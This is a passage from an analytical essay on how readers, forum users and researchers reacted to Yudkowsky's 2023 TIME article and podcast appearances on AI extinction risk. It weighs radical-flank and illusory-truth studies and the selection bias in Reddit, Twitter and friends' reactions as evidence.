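Just over a day after the first comment, jacquesthibs partly changed course. The article had caused far more of a stir than expected, and jacquesthibs could now see a path to much greater investment in alignment research, partly because Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. Following him didn't commit Bezos to anything, however. jacquesthibs still thought that events "could go in any direction", and the original fear still applied, because sympathetic people who liked using AI could walk away even if the rich and powerful took an interest.

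LessWrong readers had a similar exchange. One described the article as an attempt to heave a gigantic rock through the Overton window, and was "vaguely annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams", whose work would probably get harder. Another did not see why it would make things harder for people with other proposals. This reader worried more about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, because if that modest request failed, anyone who later proposed a better-designed pause would look bad for asking again.

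titotal, who considered Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk absurdly high, predicted on the EA Forum that the proposals would get everyone else labelled luddites and fearmongers, particularly if years went by without a catastrophe. RobertM replied that this was an empirical claim about public relations, that it did not seem obviously correct, and that it had little bearing on whether Yudkowsky was right. He also disliked the underlying advice, which he took to be that people should worry about how others see them rather than say what they believe.

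RobertM was right that titotal had offered no evidence, but one day after the article came out, nobody had evidence that it was harmless either. RobertM's point about honesty is a separate argument, because it would still apply if titotal's prediction came true. Someone can think that Yudkowsky harmed the credibility of others and was still right to speak. Despite criticizing the article, titotal ended up close to this position, objecting to what Yudkowsky believed but not to his writing the article given that belief.

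TeddyW, who works on AI and was one of the people jacquesthibs had worried about losing, also responded in the thread. TeddyW was offended by Yudkowsky's description of AI researchers rather than by the airstrikes. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers think the field is heading for catastrophe but carry on because others would continue without them. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," TeddyW wrote, saying that AI developers do not believe his predictions and do the work because they expect it to benefit humanity.

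TeddyW took a remark about many researchers as a remark about all of them. Bensinger replied that he believed TeddyW, but that he also knew of many people in machine learning who thought AI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. Linch, another user, pointed to surveys in which AI researchers often put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at a few percent. TeddyW had never met anyone who expected AI to kill everyone and still worked on it, and suspected that people at MIRI had talked themselves into an echo chamber. Linch had not met anyone building advanced AI who put the chance above 50 percent either, but reported often talking to people at OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent. Linch did not see a very large moral difference between a 5 percent and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

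A LessWrong reader also thought the article misrepresented people in the field. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, who feared her daughter would not live to grow up, and called this sort of grief "the insider conversation". The reader objected that the email came from the partner of one insider with very extreme views, and that most of TIME's readers would not know this. Another reader defended the passage, guessing that most people who build advanced AI consider extinction a serious possibility, at perhaps 5 percent or more, and that the public had no idea.

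Linch's figures suggest that both sides were partly right. Many developers accepted a risk that would alarm an ordinary reader, but few seem to have thought the catastrophe likely. If Yudkowsky had written that many of them put the risk at several percent and kept working, TeddyW would have had less to deny, and the sentence might have alarmed TIME's readers just as much. The airstrikes were part of the policy he proposed, but he could have described developers' beliefs more precisely without changing that policy.

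### Nuclear strikes and private violence

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on data centers. Others took the article as encouragement for private individuals to attack AI companies. He had proposed neither, and he began responding to both misreadings within two days.

On 30 March Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had learned from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein to say so openly. He said a treaty that works may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He acknowledged that people could reasonably argue his treaty wasn't worth those consequences, and said he had stated them to help people make that argument. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and thought it was a misuse of language to call a treaty proposal a call for violence.

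The next day he explained that he had meant the allies should destroy a dangerous data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The risk of a nuclear exchange would come from that country's retaliation, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought a plain reading of the article made this clear to anyone who hadn't already been misled about it.

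Some of Yudkowsky's supporters thought his proposal was milder than it was. Greg_Colbourn, who cried over the article and wanted everything shut down, took "rogue" to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Jason answered that such a group would still be inside some country's borders, and that it would be strange to bring up nuclear war if terrorists were the concern. Yudkowsky's clarification confirmed Jason's reading.

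The claim that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes persisted for months. In late May 2023, under a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that called for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI, a LessWrong commenter wrote that they had started to doubt Yudkowsky's judgment with the TIME article and his calls for nuclear strikes. Another reader replied that he had made no such call, that people had discussed this many times, and that there was no longer any excuse for repeating it, adding, "Please stop lying." The commenter reread the article and withdrew the claim, saying that they had misremembered and that the article referred to airstrikes and acts of war.

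After the correction, the commenter still thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, terrible at public relations, and close to hoping for war over computer chips. A third person in the thread accepted that Yudkowsky had not asked for a nuclear first strike, but could not see why it mattered so much whether the missiles flew in a first strike or in retaliation. They found the proposal deranged and described a feeling of dread. The reader who had demanded the correction then agreed that nuclear war was terrifying, and maintained only that an enforced treaty is far less alarming than a surprise nuclear attack.

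Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said he wished Altman no harm, and he rejected private violence mainly because he thought it could not work. If one executive or company disappeared, he argued, others would buy the same chips and carry on, so only a ban that applied everywhere could prevent extinction. He also argued that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it.

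He complained there about people who quoted him as saying "bombing datacenters". An airstrike is a bombing, but the phrase leaves out the treaty, the governments, and the condition that somebody has defied a ban. Without these, it could describe an individual setting off a truck bomb, the reading he most wanted to rule out.

### Responsibility for a predictable misreading

Richard Ngo posted *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023) on LessWrong three days after the TIME article appeared. He used Chris Leong's 2018 distinction between decoupling norms, under which a speaker can ask listeners to judge whether a claim is true without considering what it might imply, and contextualizing norms. LessWrong's topic page *Decoupling vs Contextualizing* explains that under contextualizing norms, people consider an idea together with much or all of the relevant context. Ngo argued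 that policy discussions strongly follow contextualizing norms, and that audiences in them often hear a value judgment as support for an aggressive act. He advised people used to decoupling to allow for this when they speak.

LessWrong users tend to be comfortable with decoupling, so one of them can say that extinction would be worse than a nuclear war and expect others to treat it as a comparison of two outcomes. An official who hears the same sentence wonders why the speaker brought it up and what the speaker wants to do. Yudkowsky's line about priorities and a full nuclear exchange invites those questions. Another LessWrong commenter observed that it hardly seems possible to make a statement with many parts to such listeners without being misinterpreted. Yudkowsky's position on nuclear risk had several parts. A coalition first had to exist, a country outside it had to build a dangerous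 data center and ignore every warning, the coalition had to strike with conventional weapons, and the country then had to respond with nuclear ones.

Ngo's argument explains the misreading better than it explains the outrage. Yudkowsky ranked two disasters and, in the same passage, recommended that governments accept a risk of one to avoid the other. People who objected to the recommendation had understood him.

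Yudkowsky put most of the blame on those who misquoted him, and where they invented a quotation he was plainly right. He was less convincing about people who misunderstood him in good faith. A LessWrong user who shared Yudkowsky's Twitter notes doubted that his meaning was as obvious as he thought, because some people on the site seemed to have skimmed the article and misunderstood it on their own. Unlike most of TIME's readers, they were used to his way of writing. Some people also had his other remarks in mind. Devin Kalish, who thought the proposal was basically fine, mentioned a deleted tweet in which Yudkowsky had argued that preventing dangerous AI would be worth a nuclear war.

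In 2026 he defended mentioning force, writing that if he had left it out, the same critics would have said he didn't realize someone might have to enforce his treaty. He also believed that wars start when countries fail to make clear in advance what they will fight over. That is a good reason for a coalition to publish its terms, but no coalition existed in March 2023, and there was nobody for a magazine article to deter. His argument from honesty fits the article better, because voters asked to support a ban should know what enforcing it might involve.

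None of this required him to leave out the facts that would have prevented the nuclear misreading. He could have said in one sentence that the strike would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear danger lay in retaliation. He made both points on Twitter two days later. The omission is easier to forgive because TIME had given him one day to write the article so that it would still be topical, but he still bears some responsibility for how careful readers understood the article.

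Kalish objected that Yudkowsky relied on the difference between legitimate and illegitimate force without saying what would make an international coalition legitimate, a gap that an extra sentence could not have filled. Kalish asked how many countries would have to join, how much of the world's population they would have to represent, and whether NATO could threaten China if it adopted the treaty. Kalish conceded that hardly anyone has a clear answer to such questions, but thought that Yudkowsky's silence let readers fill in the details as they liked and protected him from the most relevant criticism. Another LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed plan with AI policy experts and pointed to it, instead of referring vaguely to airstrikes in an emotional appeal to millions of people.

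### What people thought later

By 2025, respectable people were publicly discussing attacks on data centers. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety introduced a paper he had written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states threatened by a rival's AI project might sabotage it, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage. They wanted states to communicate clear "escalation ladders", the steps by which a response would become more severe. Unlike Yudkowsky, they were describing how rival states could deter each other and did not ask for a worldwide halt.

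In the LessWrong discussion of that paper, one reader recalled conversations with people who considered Yudkowsky's mention of military force one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. They cited Twitter threads in which opponents mocked it as evidence. The reader thought this criticism had some merit, but that these people misunderstood how such communication works.

Another commenter there thought the paper and the TIME article had fairly similar underlying ideas. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's mistake was doing so little for readers in national security. He had not described an escalation ladder or explained how countries might reach an agreement, and he relied on a general argument that busy officials had no time to assess. Officials needed concrete evidence or the word of experts. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky was too confident of doom, but was glad enough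 that he had written the article.

This commenter remembered that "I and others were worried this would look bad" for AI safety as a whole, but said the worry had since faded because concern about AI had become so common and varied. Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and the protest group PauseAI could each pursue their own approach and tell people they disagreed with the others. The commenter thought effective altruism had gone wrong by treating its reputation as common property that everyone had to protect, which gave everyone a veto over what the rest said.

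The commenter was recalling the TIME article, not the podcasts, about two years later. The recollection is useful because the commenter had shared the original fear. But the commenter said that the problem was no longer as big, so it may still have been real in 2023. The recollection also doesn't show that Yudkowsky made it easier for Hendrycks and his coauthors to discuss sabotage. A former head of Google writing in the language of deterrence might have found an audience anyway.

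William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, gave a more worrying report. He was replying to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Bensinger had defended the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MacAskill said that in a conversation the previous year, he had tried and failed to persuade someone to start giving to AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the philanthropic money going into the field. But they equated AI safety with stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and were annoyed to keep hearing an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a big factor.

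Another commenter denied that anyone who called a halt dumb could take the danger seriously. MacAskill remained undecided about whether Yudkowsky and Soares did good or harm overall by promoting their view. His story is still the most specific example of the loss jacquesthibs had predicted, because it describes one sympathetic person and one failed conversation, though MacAskill did not name the donor or give a sum. The link to the article is only a guess, and by 2024 other campaigners had also spent a year demanding a halt. The donor still believed in the danger and had lost patience only with the people asking for money to reduce it.

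## The case that the attention did more good than harm

Defenders of the 2023 appearances are usually thinking of listeners who had never heard that AI might kill people, more than of people like MacAskill's donor. They make four independent arguments: coverage was scarce, so almost any of it helped; Yudkowsky plainly meant what he said, and listeners trust that; his extreme demand made milder ones look reasonable; and he persuaded people whom nobody else would have reached.

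### Almost any coverage helps

On 31 March 2023 a forum user posted "Keep Making AI Safety News" on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The post called the recent coverage the biggest positive development in AI safety so far, and urged people in the field to accept any interview they could get. It argued that wider awareness would bring in donors and researchers, make AI companies more careful and help politicians regulate them, and that this mattered much more than careful wording or friendly reporters. Its model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who said yes to every outlet during the 2020 Democratic primary and later joined the cabinet.

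In a follow-up, the author guessed that fewer than a quarter of news pieces would be hostile, and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react badly to the rest. Even at 25 percent each, about 56 percent of readings would involve a piece that wasn't hostile and a reader who didn't react badly. The author also thought a mocking first story would do little harm because the next few would probably be serious.

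In the EA Forum thread on Yudkowsky's article, NickLaing argued more cautiously that AI risk was perhaps still at the stage where any publicity is good publicity, because many people outside tech knew nothing about it, but that this might change within months or years. Attention had been hard to get. One commenter on the follow-up post mentioned the Existential Risk Observatory, which had been trying to reach a larger audience for a few years and had succeeded only in some places.

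The follow-up post also argued that the more people hear about AI safety, the more seriously they will take it, even if the coverage is meant to debunk it. It attributed this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they have heard before.

Repetition does make statements seem truer, but the effect is small. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true those statements are, mixed in with new ones. After a correction for publication bias, repetition raised the ratings by 0.37 of a standard deviation. For news headlines, the increase was 0.17. When people had judged whether the statements were true on first reading them, it was 0.10, too small to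 distinguish from zero. When the first exposure came with a sign that the statement was false, people later believed it less than a new one.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions. But most people care less about trivia than about their own survival. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested more contentious claims, such as that a few bankers secretly orchestrated the 2008 financial crisis. A single repetition raised the average truth rating of such claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale.

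Someone who hears for the first time that AI will kill everyone is likely to wonder immediately whether it's true, and repetition increases belief least for claims that people have already judged. A story that debunks the idea could make later repetition backfire. The research therefore gives little support to the claim that even hostile coverage helps. The author's simpler point, that nobody can act on a problem they have never heard of, doesn't depend on the illusory truth effect.

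That point assumes that people come away having heard about the danger. Replying to the follow-up post, Linch worried about "nearby messages", the unintended ideas that listeners might take from a warning. A listener told that AI will be powerful and dangerous may remember only that it will be powerful, and Linch was especially reluctant to spread that message among national security officials. Linch gave DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the harm that talk about AI risk had already done, and another commenter explained that people worried about unsafe AI had started all three companies and gone on to build it.

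The post's author replied that conditions had changed, since anyone could now see what GPT-4 did and people as prominent as a former head of Google were talking about the danger. This is a good answer for Yudkowsky's appearances. After ChatGPT, investors and officials didn't need him to tell them that AI was powerful, so he probably added little to the hype. It is also a reason to give him less credit for the attention. "Keep Making AI Safety News" itself named the pause letter as the catalyst for most of the coverage.

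Attention can also do harm later. Brian Tomasik thought the TIME article would help get governments to slow AI down, but he also saw a risk that if AI kept improving for a few years and nothing very bad happened, people might decide the doomsayers had overreacted and ignore the next alarm. Attention also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the least mobilizing of the AI harms tested.

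### A speaker who means it

A LessWrong reader disliked "Keep Making AI Safety News" but admired Yudkowsky's TIME article. The reader cared more about speaking the truth than getting coverage, and warned that the media push guests into roles, such as the radical or the enemy of the AI companies, until they say things they regret or never believed. Yudkowsky's article sounded just like the rest of his writing, which the reader considered a key reason people respect him.

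In the thread on the Fridman interview, a commenter who disagreed with Yudkowsky about a lot still trusted his motives, because nobody would be around to praise him if he was right, and everyone would probably see how wrong he was if he wasn't. Another commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was sincere but thought he had more to gain than that, since his prediction might never visibly fail in his lifetime and had brought him influence that a mainstream opinion would not have.

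NickLaing thought the size of Yudkowsky's demand showed integrity. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 percent can't be expected to propose only better alignment research. Listeners can check this kind of consistency without knowing anything about AI. If Yudkowsky had told them that everyone was going to die and then asked for a six-month pause, they would have had reason to wonder whether he believed it.

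But a listener can trust a speaker's motives and still dismiss the claim, since many sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, a commenter with public relations experience said that people outside the site's circles don't value radical honesty very highly.

David Mathers went further and told NickLaing that this sort of integrity could be dangerous. He thought people whose estimates are far above those of other experts should be wary of extreme action, even if they have tried to allow for the disagreement, because otherwise somebody will end up doing things that most experts expect to be harmful. He was less worried about Yudkowsky's article, because it only recommended action to governments, which also hear from experts with more typical views. Ordinary podcast listeners may not hear from those experts, and although they can tell from Yudkowsky's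 sincerity how frightened he is, they can't tell how many experts share his fear.

### The radical flank

NickLaing mainly argued that every cause has people who believe extreme action is necessary, and that they may help its more moderate members. NickLaing wrote that the little evidence available suggested "extreme actions or talk" might make a cause more visible and increase support for its moderate groups. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. Critics of the TIME article feared a negative one, in which the radicals make people think less of the moderates.

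Some of the evidence comes from a British climate protest in November 2022, when the group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to rise most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But those people did not become more supportive of climate policies, and there were weak signs of polarization. The work later appeared in a journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

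Just Stop Oil blocked roads, whereas Yudkowsky wrote an article and gave interviews, and that difference matters. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 Americans, designed to separate what radicals want from how they pursue it. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment did the same with climate groups.

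Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 out of 100 in the second. A radical agenda made no significant difference to that support in either experiment, but it lowered support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group averaged 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical.

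Yudkowsky had a very radical agenda but ordinary tactics. If these results carry over to AI, his demand for a halt would have reduced support for him and had little effect on support for moderates. That would weaken both NickLaing's argument and the critics' claim that moderates would suffer. One could reply that talk of airstrikes is itself a tactic. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, but it reports that such tactics reduced support for the cause in its three experiments.

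Other experiments disagree even about tactics:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment, but in an American one the radicals only lost support themselves.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered experiment with 8,001 French citizens, found that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies and willingness to join the movement, and did not help a moderate group.
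- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, in Australia and Britain, in which disruptive protest could turn people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement.

How much moderates gain may depend largely on whether the audience can tell them apart from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues expected moderates to gain more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and to gain less or even lose if opponents convince the public that the two are one group. They also thought their design favored a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes.

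Some of these conditions held in March 2023. Yudkowsky's article was a reply to the pause letter, so his readers saw the moderate and radical proposals together. Opinion on AI was not yet polarized, and the subject had momentum. But newcomers had little idea who belonged to which camp. When Yudkowsky's book came out in 2025, a LessWrong reader went through a similar list of conditions and thought they roughly balanced out. The reader also doubted that the theory applied at all, because it was based on mass movements, while moderates in AI safety mostly try to influence a small number of important people. MacAskill's donor was one of these people, and seems to have treated the moderates and radicals as one group.

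Even a positive flank effect might not please Yudkowsky, since it would help people who ask for less than he thinks necessary. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this problem with a story about explorers in a collapsing cave. Some want to dig deeper and others want to leave. A third group proposes helmets and a slower descent, which makes leaving look like the extreme option. When a large rock falls, the explorers put on helmets and carry on.

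### What would have happened without him

The fourth argument, which predates the podcasts, is that Yudkowsky has persuaded many people to believe in AI risk. In the 2022 LessWrong discussion, one commenter called him "frankly terrible" at public relations. Another replied that he resembles people who are bad at it but isn't, because far fewer people would believe in the problem without him. For example, one reader in the thread said that the Yudkowsky post under discussion had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, and that they were now going to try to solve alignment themselves.

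His critics thought this counted only the people he had won over. The first commenter was more concerned about intelligent, powerful people who disliked him, because even a small hostile group could do enormous damage. The commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as the field's leading alarmist and found him "culty". Another participant thought Yudkowsky was superb at getting attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted, a skill at which they considered Sam Altman a genius. By the end, the first commenter accepted that Yudkowsky was very persuasive to people already inclined to think like LessWrong readers.

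That concession matters for 2023, because podcasts and magazines reach everyone else. The argument is weakest where it moves from his whole career to one spring. Without Yudkowsky, the field would lose two decades of essays, the researchers who read them, and LessWrong. It would keep all of these, along with the pause letter, if he had skipped only the interviews, the article and the TED talk. The loss would then be much smaller, though it would include the question a reporter asked at the White House about his article.

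Yudkowsky's long influence may not have been entirely good, either. Linch thought that early communications about AI risk, including Yudkowsky's, had done a lot of harm, though perhaps also substantial good. "Keep Making AI Safety News" agreed that his earliest advocacy, when he wanted to build advanced AI quickly, was probably bad, but doubted that his later warnings had done net harm, because nobody else was working on alignment at the time.

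### One voice among many

ThomasW, commenting on the TIME article hours after it appeared, did not expect everyone worried about AI to agree on a message or think they should. ThomasW argued that so many people were now raising the alarm that credibility would become "highly unevenly distributed" among them, and Yudkowsky's lapses needn't damage the credibility of the others. ThomasW conceded that this argument would have been weaker when there were only a few major news articles on the subject.

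If ThomasW was right, a bad interview should do less damage to other people who warn about AI risk as more of them become well known. The risk would have been greatest in February, when Bankless listeners may have known of few others, and smaller by July, when TED released its video. Even in July, it would have remained high for anyone who had heard only of Yudkowsky. The argument would fail if people who knew of several others still judged them all by him.

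Of the few known cases, two fit ThomasW's view and one does not. In 2022, when fewer other people were speaking publicly about AI risk, the commenter's brother dismissed the whole subject because of Yudkowsky. The LessWrong commenter who feared in 2023 that the TIME article would look bad for everyone later said the problem had faded. MacAskill's donor does not fit, because by 2024 someone that rich and that interested in AI almost certainly knew that others were speaking about the risk too.

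ThomasW's argument also fits poorly with the claim that Yudkowsky was indispensable. Having more people to protect the cause from his mistakes also means having more people who could raise the alarm without him. A defender could say that he was indispensable when almost nobody else was warning about AI and harmless once many people were. In that case, his appearances in the spring of 2023, when the others were just arriving, did little harm and achieved little that other people wouldn't soon have achieved.

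### The same invitations, better used

Critics can accept most of this and still object that a better-prepared speaker would have done more with the same invitations. Showing that Yudkowsky's appearances were better than silence doesn't answer that objection, and neither does his sincerity, unless preparation would have spoiled it. *We should have mandatory media communications training*, an EA Forum post, proposes training people who speak in public about the movement's causes to get ideas across more effectively without becoming slick. Even a supporter of "Keep Making AI Safety News" wanted speakers to be decently prepared, and thought that Yudkowsky had at some points sounded urgent without frothing at the mouth.

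Sending somebody else would have been difficult, at least to TED, which might not have invited a calmer speaker. It seems more realistic that Yudkowsky himself could have prepared more. One listener to the Fridman interview suggested that he answer each digression briefly and return to his argument before the host could ask a follow-up. The deadlines for the TIME article and the TED talk were short, but he had been making the same case for two decades, so before any of the podcasts he could have prepared the five-minute explanation suggested on The Motte.

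## Comment sections, polls and friends as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article partly because of what his friends had told him. He writes in it that, according to them, people outside the AI industry tended to say that maybe nobody should build such AI when they first heard about extinction risk. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support. The day after the article came out, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he was relying on these reports, and at one point he called them rumors.

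Yudkowsky's critics and defenders relied on the same kind of evidence. They quoted Reddit comments, collected tweets, showed the article to friends and repeated what their families had said. Nearly all of this evidence suffers from selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ systematically from those one wants to know about. Most people who hear a podcast never write about it, so anyone judging the reaction sees only what the others wrote, and usually only the part that a ranking system or friends show them.

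### Top comments on Reddit

Under Casey_'s LessWrong post, the commenter who gave the Fridman interview four out of ten thought Yudkowsky would have struck the average newcomer as arrogant, weird and scared. To check, a defender went to r/lexfridman, a Reddit forum for the show's audience, and compared the top-voted comments on Yudkowsky's interview with those on Sam Altman's from a few days earlier. The defender chose Reddit because YouTube seemed to filter more heavily for positive comments.

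Yudkowsky's interview with Fridman drew more favorable comments than Altman's. One listener called Yudkowsky's interview dark and worried about how much faster a computer runs than a brain. Another was glad to hear an extreme voice balance the cheerful talk about AI. The top comments on Altman's interview complained about his voice and his evasion of technical questions. One critic replied that one of the supposedly hostile comments was really making fun of Fridman, and that Altman has to be coy about his company's plans. Even if Yudkowsky did better than Altman, both could have done badly.

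The comparison's one real strength is that both men spoke to the same host in the same week, so if Fridman's listeners are generally kind or rude to guests, that should affect both threads. But sorting by votes shows what the forum's active members liked, not a sample of what listeners thought, and it favors early comments, which have had longer to collect votes. The defender admitted that the method "isn't great" but still described the comments as a relatively random sample of reactions on the internet.

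One of the quoted commenters was surprised to find so many skeptical comments about Yudkowsky in the thread, which hints that the ranking left such comments out. The commenter had followed his writing on and off, thought him brilliant, and named his 2018 conversation with Sam Harris as a favorite podcast on AI. Because this person admired Yudkowsky before the interview, the comment can't show how he came across to newcomers.

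The critic answered with one hostile tweet that had 50,000 views, and thought it probably mattered more than all the Reddit comments combined. The defender considered 50,000 a small number for Twitter, where view counts seem inflated, and vaguely remembered tweets about the interview that had twice as many views and were probably positive. A view means only that a tweet appeared on someone's screen. The Fridman interview eventually passed 1.8 million views on YouTube, so the tweet reached at most a small fraction of that number. The tweet could still have mattered more than the Reddit thread if it reached, for example, AI researchers who never heard the interview, but the critic didn't say who had seen it.

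### Nineteen tweets and a search

EA Forum users had a similar argument about the TIME article within hours of its publication. lilly wrote that the reaction on Twitter seemed okay so far. Half an hour later, jacquesthibs posted links to 19 critical tweets, in case they had very different feeds. lilly replied that they had searched Twitter for the article's link, sorted the results by latest, and still thought negative responses were in the minority.

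The 19 tweets came from 16 accounts, since three people wrote two each. More importantly, jacquesthibs gave no total to compare them with. Yudkowsky's reception would have been very bad if these were 19 of 30 tweets, but very good if they were 19 of 2,000. The list shows that some people reacted badly, and jacquesthibs noted that many others had quoted one of the tweets, but lilly had never denied that the article would alienate some people.

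lilly's method was better suited to estimating a proportion, because sorting by latest favors neither popular tweets nor the people a user already follows. But lilly gave no count either. A search for a link also finds only people who posted the link. It misses anyone who mocked a screenshot of the article or complained about it in a reply, and people who share an article may like it more than people who only talk about it.

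Both also looked at posts from the first few hours, when many of those posting probably already followed Yudkowsky or AI news. lilly was more interested in readers like their parents, who lilly thought would find the article scary and fairly sensible. Such readers mostly don't post about what they read, so a Twitter search would have missed most of them.

### lilly's four friends

lilly therefore tried something more direct and sent the article to four friends. None of the friends had any involvement in effective altruism, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. lilly didn't think they represented TIME's readers, but thought they might represent the sort of people the movement wants to reach. In the thread on Yudkowsky's article, lilly summarized their reactions:

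- The first friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts considered it possible, and wanted to slow development drastically until the right safety measures were in place.
- The second found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving is dangerous, and wanted safeguards, but called the article overwrought. This friend saw no clear reason why an AI would want our atoms, and compared the argument to Descartes' attempt to prove that God exists from the idea of a perfect being.
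- The third found the article hard to argue with, felt as unqualified to dispute it as an anti-vaxxer facing a virologist, and thought it obvious that we should slow down.
- The fourth thought the tone a little over the top and saw gaps in the argument. This friend still expected AI to make the world better, while admitting to a possible bias toward optimism, and agreed that there should be more safeguards.

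lilly took some care over this. They had talked about AI risk with only one of the four before, and didn't work on AI, so the friends had little reason to flatter them. lilly also checked the summary with the friends. Aaron Gertler, another forum user, called the comment fantastic and said the forum doesn't hear enough from normal people responding thoughtfully to a friend. jacquesthibs planned to try the article on friends too, most of them in fairly rural parts of Canada and none of them in tech.

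None of lilly's four friends rejected the message outright, but a sample of four is too small to rule out much. If a share p of people like them would reject the message, the chance that four in a row don't is (1 − p)⁴. If p is 20 percent, that chance is about 41 percent, so lilly's result would be unremarkable. Even if p is 50 percent, the chance is about 6 percent. Statisticians conventionally rule out only values of p that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53, so by that standard we can rule out only rejection rates above about 53 percent.

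So up to about 53 percent of similar people might still have rejected the message. That is an upper limit, and the true figure could well be much lower. To bring the limit down to 10 percent, lilly would have needed 29 friends, none of whom rejected the message. The calculation also treats the four friends as a random sample from a larger group of similar people, but lilly picked them, and friends of the same person tend to have a lot in common.

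The result also depends on what counts as a bad reaction. Two of the four disliked the tone. A critic worried about tone would count both as bad reactions, which makes the rate half, and the same sort of calculation gives a range from about 7 to 93 percent for people like the four. But the two who disliked the tone also wanted more safeguards.

It is less clear whether he changed their minds, because lilly reported only what they thought after reading the article. Other friends and relatives of lilly's had been growing worried about AI for months. According to lilly's summary, none of the four endorsed the indefinite worldwide halt Yudkowsky had asked for. They wanted safeguards or a slowdown, which is closer to what the pause letter proposed.

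Three of the friends said that Yudkowsky or the experts knew far more about the subject than they did. This is the kind of credibility at issue, but it may be fragile, because the first friend deferred to experts in general, and most experts put the risk much lower than Yudkowsky does. The friends had read an edited article rather than watched him argue for three hours, so their reactions have no bearing on the complaints about jargon and hats.

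Wil Perkins objected to this test, saying the article could turn newcomers against effective altruism. lilly replied that the article never mentions effective altruism and that the friends had been open to its ideas. niplav thought that with so few readers, the information gained outweighed any damage. Larks disliked seeing someone criticized on public relations grounds for sharing true and widely available information while doing something useful. These replies answer the complaint about lilly's conduct well, but they don't settle whether Perkins was right about newcomers, because lilly's summary covers what the friends thought of AI and the article, not what they thought of the movement.

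### Reactions reported at second hand

One commenter under Casey_'s post said that every reaction they had heard from outside the rationalist community ranged from bad to "actively irritated with the whole topic and the whole community". They concluded that Yudkowsky's approach on the podcasts was doing much more harm than good. Another commenter thought the effect had been positive so far, though it was early to say. A friend of theirs who had never read LessWrong was blogging about why we are all going to die, and their wife, who had never taken much interest in AI, was getting TikTok videos in which people said the same.

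Both commenters may well have reported accurately what they saw. The first didn't say how many people had reacted or which appearance they had heard. Someone annoyed by a podcast on AI doom is likely to complain to the one acquaintance they know cares about it, while someone who came away slightly more worried has less reason to bring it up. The second commenter may have noticed the videos because the subject was already on their mind. Someone can also receive a video about extinction without believing it, and the commenter didn't say what the wife thought of the videos. The commenter also didn't connect the videos or the blog to Yudkowsky in particular, and the pause letter was in the news at the same time.

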